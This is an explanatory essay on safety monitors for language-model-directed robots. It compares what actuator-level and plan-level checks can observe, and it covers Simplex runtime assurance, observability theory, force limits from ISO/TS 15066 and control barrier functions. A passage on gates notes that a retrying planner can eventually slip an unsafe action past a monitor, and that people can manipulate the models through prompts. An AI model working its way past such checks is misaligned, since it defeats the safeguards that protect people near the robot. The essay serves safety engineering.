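# Harms That Actuator-Level Monitors Cannot See and Harms That Plan-Level Monitors Cannot See

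## A robot directed by a language model and the two points where it is checked

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to respond in ordinary language. Engineers use such models to turn an instruction like "clear the table" into a list of steps for a robot to carry out. Separate software usually works out the arm's path, and a controller moves the joints along it, correcting them many times a second. Monitors can therefore check both the plan that the model writes and the motion that the robot makes.

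Engineers can put a safety check at either of two points in a robot directed by a language model. An actuator-level monitor checks the robot's motion (an actuator is a motor or other part that produces movement), and a plan-level monitor checks the language model's plan. Some harms are invisible to one of these monitors because it never receives the information that would reveal them.

In the first of two household cases, a robot puts a metal object in a microwave oven and starts it. Its arm never exceeds a joint limit or comes near a collision. What information would a check on the motion need to receive to stop this in time?

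Other harms appear only in how the robot moves. Suppose the plan is "wipe the table", and the arm carries it out with a fast sweep through the space where someone's hand is resting. A monitor that checks only the plan would miss the sweep because the plan does not mention it.

### From an instruction to the motors

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example command "bring me a bottle of water from the kitchen". The robot has a library of skills, which are ready-made routines such as moving to a named place or grabbing a named object. The language model picks skills and puts them in order: go to the kitchen, grab the bottle, come back. At this stage the plan is entirely in words, and it names a bottle without giving its position to the centimetre or the force of the grip.

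Some systems ask the model for the whole plan at once, and others ask for one step at a time. *TypeGo* (2026), which describes a software runtime for robots, points out drawbacks to both. With a whole plan, the robot starts moving later and cannot adjust if something in the room is moved. With one step at a time, the robot can adjust, but it stands still between actions while the system assembles the next query.

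*Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) describes how one such system turns a plan into motion. A second program translates each subtask into a call to a specific routine, such as a request to move the gripper by a given amount. A motion-planning package called MoveIt2 receives the call and solves the inverse kinematics, which means finding joint angles that put the gripper where it should be. It then computes a path that avoids collisions and keeps each joint within its limits. At this stage, the system represents the bottle as, at most, a location and a shape to avoid. The result is a trajectory, a series of joint positions with times attached.

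The controller turns the trajectory into motor commands. For a typical research arm, Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview* gives a rate of 1,000 commands a second, each setting joint torques, positions or velocities. Joint measurements come back at the same rate. Franka also lists estimates of the outside forces on the arm, which the robot can use to detect that it has touched something.

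The plan changes far more slowly than the commands to the actuators. In *LLM-guided Planar Loco-Manipulation for Quadruped Robots* (2026), the language model runs about once a second, the learned movement policy 50 times and the joint controller 200 times. Many systems plan more slowly. *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models* (2025) reports timings that add up to a few seconds per command. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), planners that write program code need tens of seconds per call, and the scene has already changed by the time the arm moves. The gap varies between systems, since the same survey reports smaller planning models that run at 7 to 10 Hz above an action model at 120 to 200 Hz. Still, if a slow planner takes five seconds to produce one answer, a 1 kHz controller issues 5,000 commands in that time.

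Some information is lost between the language model and the motors. Text is the easiest hand-over for a person to read, but as *Neuro Inspired Robotics* notes, it carries little information about pose and none about contact or timing. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, call this the symbolic–physical gap. They write that information can be lost when software abstracts sensor readings into symbols, derives a decision from them, or translates the decision back into physical control. Some designs don't use text for the hand-over. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the company's account of its own humanoid robot, describes a slow reasoning layer that passes latents (strings of numbers with no fixed meaning in words) to a layer that sets joint targets at 200 Hz. Below that, a third layer issues actuator commands at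 1 kHz. Vision-language-action models (VLAs), which map camera images and an instruction directly to motion commands, need not produce a written plan.

### Runtime assurance and the Simplex architecture

Runtime assurance, the idea of placing an independent check between an unreliable decision-maker and a dangerous machine, is older than language models. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) introduces the idea with an incident from May 2016. A student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the desert.

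In general, a primary controller proposes a command, and the assurance mechanism checks whether it is safe given the machine's current state. The mechanism passes a safe command through unchanged and replaces an unsafe one. Some mechanisms, called safety filters, substitute the nearest safe command, often using control barrier functions.

The Simplex architecture uses a switch instead. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, a NASA paper, set out its parts. There is an advanced controller, which may perform very well but which nobody has verified, and a simpler fallback controller that the designers do trust. A monitor evaluates a switching condition, call it M, at least once every τ seconds. The rule is then short:

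- If M holds, the advanced controller keeps control until the next check.
- If M fails, the fallback takes over.

A full design also needs a rule for returning control to the advanced controller. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module does this once the system is safe and stable again.

Choosing M is the hard part. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checking whether the next state is acceptable is not enough, because machines have inertia and by then it may be too late to correct anything. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer avoid the crash. M therefore has to fail while the fallback can still work. If a car at distance d from the wall can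 brake at a rate a, its speed must not exceed √(2ad), and the real threshold has to be lower because the car keeps moving between checks. Slagel and colleagues discovered the limit on τ for their braking example only while proving it safe.

The fallback must also keep the system safe. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, cites the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller should stay within the range that a simpler one, based on the control laws of the 747, can stabilise. For a car, Mehmood and colleagues suggest steering to the roadside and stopping. Stopping is often enough for a robot arm, but not always. Kim and colleagues describe a child walking towards the path of a robot carrying a hot pan, which the robot would still be holding if it froze.

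### Why the language model takes the untrusted role

Verifying a controller means showing, by proof or sufficient testing, that it meets its requirements. Nobody knows how to do this for a large language model that accepts any instruction in any kitchen. Zheng and colleagues report that formal verification of such models faces severe problems of scale and specification, since someone would first have to define correct behaviour. They recommend against making the model the trusted core of a machine. The known faults listed by Kim and colleagues also support this recommendation. These models invent facts, have a weak grasp of where things are in space and calibrate their uncertainty poorly, and people can manipulate them through the wording of a prompt or the camera's images.

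Simplex was built for components that cannot be verified. Sha compares such a component to a patient after surgery who can press a button for more morphine. No one can verify the patient, but the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. The same reasoning applies to a neural network. The safety argument depends on the monitor, the fallback and a model of how the machine moves, not on how the proposal was produced. A company can therefore replace the language model with a newer version without repeating the argument. This is a large part of the approach's appeal, although Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

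"Whatever the patient does" holds only under certain conditions. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft paper by Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), works them out. One is that the untrusted component must have no other route to the actuators. Another concerns retries, which matter a good deal for language models because a planner whose proposal is refused will commonly propose something else. Suppose a gate wrongly admits an unsafe action 5% of the time, and its errors on different proposals are independent. If all the proposals are unsafe and the planner keeps trying, even without malice, the chance that one gets through is 1 − 0.95ⁿ after n attempts, which is 40% after ten and 92% after fifty. Wan and colleagues propose that the gate certify a whole set of actions at once, with a bound on the probability that the set contains any unsafe one.

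The guarantee covers only the property that the designers wrote into the monitor. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that in the driving literature this property has mostly been physical: avoid collisions, stay on the drivable surface, keep a local manoeuvre feasible. A perfect Simplex monitor of this kind would prevent a robot's language model from causing collisions. It could stop a harmful plan, such as heating a metal object, only if the monitor's inputs contained some sign of the harm.

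### What each monitor receives

An actuator-level monitor receives data on commanded or measured motion, including joint positions and speeds, forces, and distances to nearby surfaces. It runs at or near the rate of the control loop, so it may check hundreds of times during a single reach. It does not receive the instruction or the plan, so its inputs are nearly the same for a can and a cardboard box of the same size and weight in the same place.

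A plan-level monitor receives the instruction, the steps of the plan and a symbolic state, which describes the scene in true-or-false statements such as "the can is in the microwave". It runs before a step begins or between steps and does not receive the trajectory, so its input is the same text whether the arm carries out a step slowly or violently.

A monitor's type depends only on its input. A plan-level monitor might be a handful of hand-written rules or a second language model, and a more intelligent monitor with the same input is still the same type.

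Checking at several levels is established practice in aviation. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design for an unmanned aircraft in which separate monitors check stability, the commands for following waypoints, the waypoints themselves and the assignment of tasks. Kim and colleagues propose two gates for robots that use large pretrained models. The decision gate screens plans and can send them back for replanning, while the action gate constrains commands before they reach the motors. The gates correspond roughly to the plan-level and actuator-level monitors, but they can also intervene. The decision gate is only a loose match for the plan-level monitor, because it may also use risk signals from perception and control.

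### Hazard, harm and failed task

Hobbs and colleagues define safety as freedom from conditions that would, in a worst-case environment, lead to an unacceptable loss. The condition is a hazard, and the loss, such as an injury or a burnt kitchen, is the harm. Metal in a switched-off microwave is a hazard that someone can still remove. Once the oven runs and starts a fire, there is a harm. A monitor has to act after the hazard appears and before the harm occurs, and for some hazards that interval is very short.

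A task can fail without causing harm, as when the robot drops the sponge or never finds the kitchen and the table stays dirty. Hobbs and colleagues count mission failure among the unacceptable losses, which makes sense for a military aircraft, but for a household robot it would put an unwiped table in the same category as a burnt hand. Wan and colleagues separate task failure from safety violations. In their analysis, the quality of the untrusted component affects how often the gate refuses and whether the task succeeds, but it doesn't change the bound on safety violations.

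A robot that heats the metal object as instructed has completed its task, so a high success rate is no evidence of safety. A monitor that rejects every command prevents every harm that movement could cause, but Mehmood and colleagues note that such a monitor is trivial to build. They therefore require a second property, transparency, which means that under ideal monitoring and backup planning, a controller should keep control throughout if its commands always leave a safe way out.

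## What it means for a harm to be invisible to a monitor

A harm is invisible to a monitor when the monitor's input is the same as it would be if nothing were wrong. Most other causes of a missed harm can be fixed without changing the input, by writing another rule, installing a better model or buying a faster computer, but none of these helps with an invisible harm.

### The definition

An execution x is one complete course of events, consisting of the instruction, the plan, the motion and what happens in the surroundings. The function O maps x to everything a given monitor receives about it, and Oₜ(x) is the part received by time t. For an actuator-level monitor, Oₜ(x) is the motion data up to time t.

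Every preventable harm also has a last useful moment, T, which is the latest time at which stopping or changing the action still prevents it. A harmful execution x is invisible to the monitor if there is some harmless execution y such that

Oₜ(x) = Oₜ(y) for every t up to T.

The two records may differ after T. For example, smoke on a camera feed distinguishes a burning oven from a working one, but only after the fire has started.

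T, the last moment at which an intervention could prevent the harm, is often hard to pin down. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) from Google DeepMind's robotics team generated short videos of everyday accidents from hospital injury reports and asked five people per video to identify this moment. They kept only videos whose answers had a standard deviation below one second. Even in these clearer cases, people can disagree by a good fraction of a second, so a cautious designer would use an early estimate of T.

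Now take any decision rule D that reads the record so far and returns "allow" or "stop". Up to T, its input is the same for x and y, so its output is the same too:

D(Oₜ(x)) = D(Oₜ(y)).

D cannot stop the harmful execution x in time without also stopping the harmless execution y. Intervening changes what happens next, but D's first intervention must come at the same time in both executions because D has affected neither of them before then. More memory doesn't help, since D already has the whole record, and neither does randomness, since the same record gives the same probability of stopping. This is true whether D is a hand-written threshold or a language model of any size.

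Whether a harm is invisible to a monitor depends on which executions are possible. If a robot's only job were to put cans in a microwave, no harmless execution would look the same to the monitor, so the monitor could stop the robot whenever it tried to load the microwave.

### A thousand microwave loadings

Suppose a robot loads a microwave 1,000 times and 20 of the loads contain metal. Suppose also that the joint signals are indistinguishable in the two cases. A monitor that receives only those signals can control how often it stops the robot, but not whether it stops the right loadings. If it stops a fraction q of them, it catches 20q metal loads on average and blocks 980q harmless ones. The share of its stops that are right is

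20q / (20q + 980q) = 2%.

| Fraction stopped (q) | Metal loads caught | Harmless loads blocked | Stops that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 98 | 2% |
| 50% | 10 | 490 | 2% |
| 100% | 20 | 980 | 2% |

Two percent is the share of all loads that contain metal, so stopping loads at random would work just as well. Adjusting the sensitivity doesn't produce a good compromise either. Let a missed metal load cost C and a needless stop cost c. The expected cost is 20(1 − q)C + 980qc, which is linear in q, so it is always lowest at one end of the range. The monitor should stop every load if C is more than 49 times c and no loads if it is less, and neither policy uses the joint signals.

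Real sensor readings are noisy and never match exactly, so in practice we compare the distribution of readings from harmful executions with the distribution from harmless ones. A monitor can stop harmful executions at a rate that exceeds its rate for harmless ones by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. If that distance is 0.05, a monitor that stops 90% of the metal loads must also stop at least 85% of the harmless ones.

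*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes an experiment close to this situation. A real robot arm tilted an opaque bottle over a plate. The bottle was either empty or filled with rice, and a spill counted as a failure. A wrist camera could show the grains once they were out, but not whether the bottle contained any before that. A safety controller, calibrated to let through roughly 12% of the spills, was run 50 times with each bottle. With the camera alone, it prevented most spills only by stopping most harmless pours too, overriding 86% of the runs with a filled bottle and 82% of the runs with an empty one. When a touch sensor on the finger was added, the figures were 86% and 40%.

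Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy also suggest a way to measure how much an observation reveals. Let Y be the label "safe" or "unsafe" and X the observation. Their measure is the mutual information

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. Dividing by H(Y) gives a score from 0, when the observation reveals nothing, to 1, when it settles the matter. In a second task, the robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep it below 72°C. Ordinary camera images scored 0.22 and infrared images 0.80. Plain accuracy made the two look much closer, at 87% and 97%, for the same reason that a monitor which never stops the microwave is right about 98% of loadings. The scores are lower bounds, which the team estimated with a simple classifier on top of a learned encoding of the images. A low score may therefore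 reflect a poor encoding as well as an uninformative camera.

### Missing rules, errors of judgement and lateness

A monitor can miss a harm that is visible to it, because the evidence is in its record but no rule checks for it. For example, a plan-level monitor might receive the statements "the fork is metal" and "the fork is in the microwave" while its rules forbid only heating cans. Adding a rule would fix this, although finding every rule needed can be hard. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) discusses a security policy that forbids a program to send messages after reading a file. The policy works only if its definition of "send" includes every way of sending a message, and some of those may be deep inside the program.

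An error of judgement is different from invisibility, because the monitor has both the signal and a check for it but produces the wrong answer. When Jindal and colleagues described dangerous situations in text, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the most likely injury with an average accuracy of 92.3%. On videos, accuracy was 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5. Human raters who watched the same videos mostly agreed on the answers, so the videos contained the necessary information. Newer models have since replaced all three, and better models are the natural remedy for this kind of error, but it still occurs. *ReAP* (2026), which presents a failure monitor for robots, cites recent work in which vision-language models still have difficulty with fine visual differences between successful and failed executions.

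The wax experiment shows how easily a monitor's wrong decision can be mistaken for an inability to detect the harm. With only an ordinary camera, the safety filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials, whereas a filter that also received infrared images lifted it every time. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy then trained another filter to predict infrared images, but gave it only the ordinary camera in use. This filter also lifted the pan in all 20 trials, so the first filter had failed partly because it had not learned what to do. The retrained filter lifted the pan earlier and at more variable temperatures than the one with infrared, which suggests that it still could not detect how close the wax was to overheating. Lifting early did not count as an error in this test, because every trial called for a lift.

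A correct verdict can also arrive too late. If a judge takes 2 seconds to reach a verdict, an arm moving at 1 m/s travels 2 metres in that time. In general, if the signal appears at time s and the monitor takes δ seconds to respond, the response is useful only if s + δ ≤ T.

Some current monitors are much slower than that judge. In *Replanning Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision-Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual-Correction* (2026), checking a robot's proposed action takes about 13 seconds, and checking the result takes just under 10. *Foresight* (2026) reports a far quicker learned failure detector, which needs about 183 milliseconds per call on a single data-centre GPU. The same arm would move 18 centimetres in that time.

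Faster hardware can help a monitor deliver its verdict in time, but the robot can also move more slowly or wait for the verdict before it starts a step. If the robot can't wait, its controller can plan for the delay. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a flying robot whose language model took 1.5 seconds to respond after a fast detector had flagged an anomaly. One controller kept several recovery plans ready but ignored the delay. The feasible recoveries changed before the model responded, and the robot crash-landed in an unsafe area. With a controller that allowed for the delay, the robot landed safely.

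| Kind of miss | Better model | More rules | Faster hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible harm | No | No | No |
| Missing rule | Sometimes, if the model covers cases that nobody listed | Yes | No |
| Error of judgement | Yes | Sometimes, for errors that someone foresaw | Only by leaving time for more reasoning |
| Lateness | Only if it is also quicker | Sometimes, if a simple rule can replace a slow judge | Yes |

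Fixes for late verdicts can conflict with fixes for wrong ones. Jindal and colleagues found that smaller, faster models were generally worse at judging danger than larger ones, so a team that switches to a small model to avoid late verdicts may get more wrong ones. An invisible harm requires a different fix. Either the monitor must receive a new input, or the robot's surroundings must change so that the harmful execution can no longer occur.

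### Observability and enforceable policies

Control theorists studied the same problem decades before anyone connected a language model to a robot. In *On observability of discrete-event systems*, Lin and Wonham (1988) consider a machine that produces a sequence of events and a supervisor that observes only some of those events and can disable only some of them. They ask when the supervisor can make the machine meet a given specification under these limits.

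Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013), in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, explain the condition with what they call lookalike strings. Two sequences of events are lookalikes if they are identical once all unobservable events are deleted. Suppose two lookalikes are both permitted so far, and the same next event is possible after each. The set of permitted sequences is observable if, in every such case, it permits that event after both or after neither.

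In the kitchen, s could be "a cardboard box goes in", s′ "a can goes in" and σ "the oven starts". K permits σ after s and forbids it after s′. To a supervisor that registers only that an object went in, the two sequences are lookalikes, so K is not observable. A supervisor that enforces exactly K exists only if K is observable and also controllable, meaning that K never relies on preventing an event that the supervisor has no power to disable. Here there is none. The result also works in the other direction, since apart from a technical condition on how sequences end, the two properties together guarantee that a suitable supervisor exists. (A further notion, co-observability, deals with several supervisors that each observe different events.)

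Moving one sensor per vehicle can make a workable supervisor impossible. Su's lecture notes, *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation*, give the example of two cars that pass through a warehouse and must never share any of its first three tracks. With sensors at the entrances to Tracks 1 and 4, a single traffic light at Track 1 prevents every collision. If the Track 4 sensors are moved to the entrance of Track 3, the design procedure finds no workable supervisor. The supervisor can no longer distinguish a car on Track 3 from one that has already left it, so it can never safely let the other car in.

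Computer security has a counterpart to invisibility, called opacity. Yin (2026), in *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems*, defines a system as opaque if an outside observer can never be certain that the system is in a secret state. For every secret sequence s there must be a non-secret sequence t with P(s) = P(t), which is the same condition with "secret" in place of "harmful". A variant called pre-opacity requires that the observer cannot predict a secret state a given number of steps ahead, much as a safety monitor may be unable to foresee a harm before T. *On Opacity Verification for Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) also defines weak opacity, which requires only that some secret sequences have a matching non-secret sequence. Weak opacity fits a robot more closely because only some harms are invisible to a given monitor.

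These parallels also suggest that finding every invisible harm would be very hard. Yin explains that an algorithm checking a finite model for opacity generally has to track sets of states the system might be in, and a system with n states has 2ⁿ such sets. A kitchen has far too many states for that, so engineers have to look for individual pairs of harmful and harmless executions.

Schneider asks a related question about monitors that follow a program's steps and halt it before it breaks a policy. Such a monitor has no information about the future or about other ways the program might have run. He shows that it can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

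- Each execution complies or fails by itself, without comparison with others.
- Once an execution has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can put it right.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Policies of this kind are called safety properties, and "never heat metal" is one of them. Yet an actuator-level monitor that gets no information about the metal can't enforce it. As Basin et al. (2012) spell out, Schneider's setting assumes that inspecting the sequence of a system's actions is enough to decide whether the system complies with the policy. A record of an arm's joint movements doesn't meet this assumption because it doesn't include the action "heat metal".

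Such a monitor could still enforce a stricter policy, like "never start the microwave". Schneider points out that enforcing a stricter policy always enforces the weaker one too, but may forbid executions that break no rule. In the microwave example, the stricter policy would block all 980 harmless loads.

He also describes a safety property that no monitor of this type can enforce, even when it receives every relevant fact: nobody may be denied a resource for more than a fixed number of seconds. The monitor can halt the program, but time keeps passing and the limit can still be exceeded. A household equivalent is "no pan stays on a lit ring for more than ten minutes", since freezing the robot would leave the pan on the heat.

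### Why a lower layer cannot recover what an interface drops

The monitors in these examples lack information that another part of the robot may well have. The language model may have read the word "can" a few seconds before the arm moved. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot failures and attacks on robots, traces such gaps to the interfaces between layers, which it calls lossy. It says the top layer reduces an instruction to a symbolic goal, the planning layer reduces the goal to geometric constraints and costs, and the controller receives a reference trajectory without any of the reasons behind it. Each layer can do its job correctly while the robot as a whole does something dangerous.

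Ma and colleagues write that lower layers cannot recover safety information once an interface has discarded it. The reason is simple. Let z be the message that crosses the interface, and suppose that it is the same trajectory for a can and a box. Anything that a lower layer computes from z alone is then also the same for both, however elaborate the computation. Information theory has a general version of this fact, the data-processing inequality. For any function f,

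I(Y; f(Z)) ≤ I(Y; Z),

so no processing of the message can increase what it reveals about whether the execution is safe.

Ma and colleagues note that a plan encodes what to do but not why its constraints matter, so a controller cannot separate harmless deviations from dangerous ones. This can matter even when the goal is harmless. If something nudges a robot arm three centimetres off its path, the deviation may be fine when the arm is holding a sponge and serious when it is holding a knife, even though the trajectory is the same.

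Their claim needs qualifying because a lower layer may receive the missing fact by another route. In the rice experiment, for example, the touch sensor supplied evidence about the bottle's contents that the camera could not. Engineers can also widen the interface, for instance by sending the label "metal" or a speed limit along with the trajectory.

A plan-level monitor has a different difficulty with motion. When it reads "wipe the table", the motion planner in most systems has not yet computed a trajectory, so there is none for an interface to drop. Many concrete motions, called refinements, could carry out that step, and some may be dangerous. The monitor could wait for the trajectory and read that too, but then its input would no longer be only the plan.

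## What an actuator-level monitor measures and computes

Most checks in an actuator-level monitor compare a sensor reading or a value from the arm's planned trajectory with a limit, so they can run on every command.

### From sensor readings to positions and forces

A joint encoder measures the angle of one joint. The monitor computes the joint's speed from successive readings, and it computes the gripper's position from all the joint angles and the lengths of the arm's links. Motor current gives a rough measure of the torque, or turning force, at each joint, and some arms have joint torque sensors as well. A model of the arm's dynamics predicts the torque each motion should need. If the measured torque differs from the prediction, something is probably pushing on the arm.

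The monitor also needs the point of contact to convert a torque into a contact force. *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops* describes a trial in which researchers set a KUKA arm's torque limit to 25 newton-metres. At 0.8 metres from the joint, where the arm came closest to participants, this corresponds to 25 / 0.8 = 31.25 N. If someone had touched the arm 0.2 metres from the joint, the same torque would have corresponded to 125 N. A force-torque sensor at the wrist measures the load on the gripper more directly, but does not detect a collision at the elbow.

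Distance sensors cover the space around the arm. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists laser scanners on the robot, overhead cameras and time-of-flight sensors, which measure how long light takes to return from a surface. Many monitors also use a geometric model of the scene, in which simple shapes represent the table, the walls and nearby objects. A soup can and a candle may both appear as cylinders. Engineers enter these shapes in advance, or a depth camera supplies them.

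### Limits on joints, speed and distance

The simplest check keeps each joint's angle, speed and torque within fixed bounds. Engineers can tighten the bounds to keep the arm out of part of a room, and *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* describes doing this with mechanical stops on the robot. *Safely and autonomously cutting meat with a collaborative robot arm* combines speed and torque limits with a spatial boundary that confines the arm to a region above the cutting board, away from the person working beside it.

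Limiting the speed of each joint doesn't by itself limit the speed of the gripper. Suppose an arm is held straight, with the gripper 0.8 metres from the shoulder and 0.5 metres from the elbow. If both joints turn the same way at 1 radian per second, the gripper moves at 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 m/s, even though neither joint is turning especially fast. A separate limit on gripper speed covers this case.

To check for collisions, the monitor calculates the shortest distance between the shapes representing the arm and those representing the scene, either at the arm's present position or at points along the planned trajectory. These points have to be close together because an arm moving at 1 m/s travels 5 centimetres between checks spaced 0.05 seconds apart, so it could pass through a thin object without any check finding an overlap.

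The robot must keep a larger distance from people because they move too. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops when someone comes too close. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm that is moving towards them at 1 m/s. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to brake steadily to a halt. In that time the person covers 0.64 metres and the arm covers 0.25 metres, so the robot must start to react when they are at least 0.89 metres apart, plus an allowance for sensor error.

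### How hard a moving arm hits a hand

Sometimes a robot has to work closer to people than this. A method called power and force limiting allows the arm to touch someone but keeps it slow enough that the contact doesn't hurt. The monitor therefore needs a relation between speed and force. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) derives this relation step by step.

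Treat the arm as a mass m_R moving at speed v and the body part as a mass m_H at rest, with a spring of stiffness k between them to represent the soft tissue. The spring is most compressed when both masses move at the same speed. By conservation of momentum, that speed is

v* = m_R v / (m_R + m_H).

The two masses now have less kinetic energy than the arm had before contact. The difference is

½m_R v² − ½(m_R + m_H)v*² = ½μv², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H).

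The quantity μ is called the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses. The lost kinetic energy has gone into the spring, which stores F²/(2k) when it pushes with force F. Setting ½μv² equal to F²/(2k) gives

F = v√(μk).

The force is therefore proportional to the speed, so a monitor can convert a force limit into a speed limit, v_max = F_max / √(μk). Zanella and colleagues point out that this limit holds whether or not the arm bounces off afterwards, because the force has already peaked by then.

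The values for the body come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016. Its force limits mark roughly where pain begins, well short of serious injury. Zanella and colleagues trace them partly to a University of Mainz project that measured the onset of pain in 100 healthy adults across 29 body regions. The table gives some of the values that Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi reproduce. The last column gives the formula's results for an arm with an effective mass of 8 kg.

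| Body part | Force limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Speed at which the force reaches the limit (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.14 |
| Chest | 140 | 25 | 40 | 0.34 |
| Thigh and knee | 220 | 50 | 75 | 0.37 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 10 | 40 | 0.43 |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 | 40 | 2 | 0.63 |
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 75 | 0.6 | 0.68 |

The permitted speed is higher for the hand than for the thigh, even though the hand's force limit is lower, because the hand is light and the arm easily pushes it aside. The speeds in the table are conservative for a brief knock, since the limits in the second column apply to sustained contact. For the back of the hand, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives a limit of 280 N during the first half second and 140 N after that. With the higher limit, the permitted speed doubles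 to 1.37 m/s.

If the hand is trapped against a table, it can't move away, so Zanella and colleagues recommend treating m_H as infinite, which raises the reduced mass from 0.56 kg to the arm's 8 kg. With the 140 N limit, the permitted speed falls to 0.18 m/s, less than a seventh of the speed allowed for a brief knock to a free hand. The formula in ISO/TS 15066 doesn't include this case. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a research paper on how engineers interpret the specification, compares calculations for free and trapped hands. Readings from the arm can't show before contact which calculation applies, so a designer must either add a sensor that can or always assume the worse case.

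The arm's effective mass is uncertain as well. ISO/TS 15066 permits a simple estimate, half the mass of the moving parts plus the load, so 14 kg of moving parts and a 1 kg load give the 8 kg used above. A more exact calculation takes account of the arm's pose and the direction u of the impact:

1/m_R = uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u.

M describes how the arm's mass resists joint motion, and J relates joint speeds to the speed of the contact point. Zanella and colleagues report that the simple estimate is often too cautious, but in some poses is too low and would permit an unsafe speed.

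A monitor also has to combine force limits with pressure limits. In the sheltered workshop trial, the researchers used limits of 65 N and 110 N/cm² for the face. A force of 65 N spread over 1 cm² satisfies both, but over 0.5 cm² it produces 130 N/cm² and exceeds the pressure limit. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* notes that ISO/TS 15066 doesn't allow sharp shapes on the surface of a collaborative robot, but a robot that meets this rule can still pick up a fork. The monitor would need the fork's shape as an input, because it can't detect the sharp points from the arm's speed or joint torques.

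### What the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 changed

ISO/TS 15066 began as a supplement to ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots. In 2025 ISO published a new edition of that standard's second part, ISO's *Robotics*, which incorporates the requirements for robots that work alongside people. Zanella and colleagues report that the contact limits moved into Annex M unchanged, although the original specification, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), had said that the values were expected to evolve. Annex M is informative, so it offers guidance, whereas Annex L, on separation distances, is normative and forms part of the requirements.

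The new edition does not apply to household robots, so a company that builds a kitchen robot can use the limits but can't claim that the standard covers its product. It also excludes loads that are dangerous by nature, such as molten metal and acid. The ISO introduction contrasts a hot metal bolt, which is small but harmful, with a large, harmless box of paper tissues. A robot can estimate the weight of each fairly well from its joint torques, but it can't use them to determine which would burn someone.

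### Control barrier functions

A safety filter based on a control barrier function slows the arm progressively as it nears an object, whereas a monitor that halts the arm whenever it comes within 5 centimetres of an object acts abruptly and perhaps too late. The designer of the filter chooses a function h(x) of the robot's state x, such as its position, so that h(x) is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. To prevent collisions, h(x) can be the distance to the nearest object minus a margin.

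The filter then limits how quickly h may fall. For a command u, the condition is

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. At the boundary the right-hand side is zero, so h may not fall at all. A robot that starts in the safe set and always meets this condition therefore stays in it.

When the controller proposes a command u_nom, the filter looks for the closest command that meets the condition:

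u_safe = the u that minimises ‖u − u_nom‖², subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Suppose a gripper moves in a straight line towards a glass and must stay at least 5 centimetres from it. Then h is the gap minus 0.05 metres, and if the gripper approaches at speed v, ḣ = −v. With α(h) = 2h, the condition becomes v ≤ 2h, and the optimisation returns the smaller of the requested speed and 2h. The table shows the results when the requested speed stays at 0.6 m/s.

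| Gap to the glass (m) | h (m) | Highest permitted speed (m/s) | Speed after filtering (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In three dimensions, this kind of filter reduces only the part of the gripper's velocity that points towards the glass, so the gripper can still slide past it.

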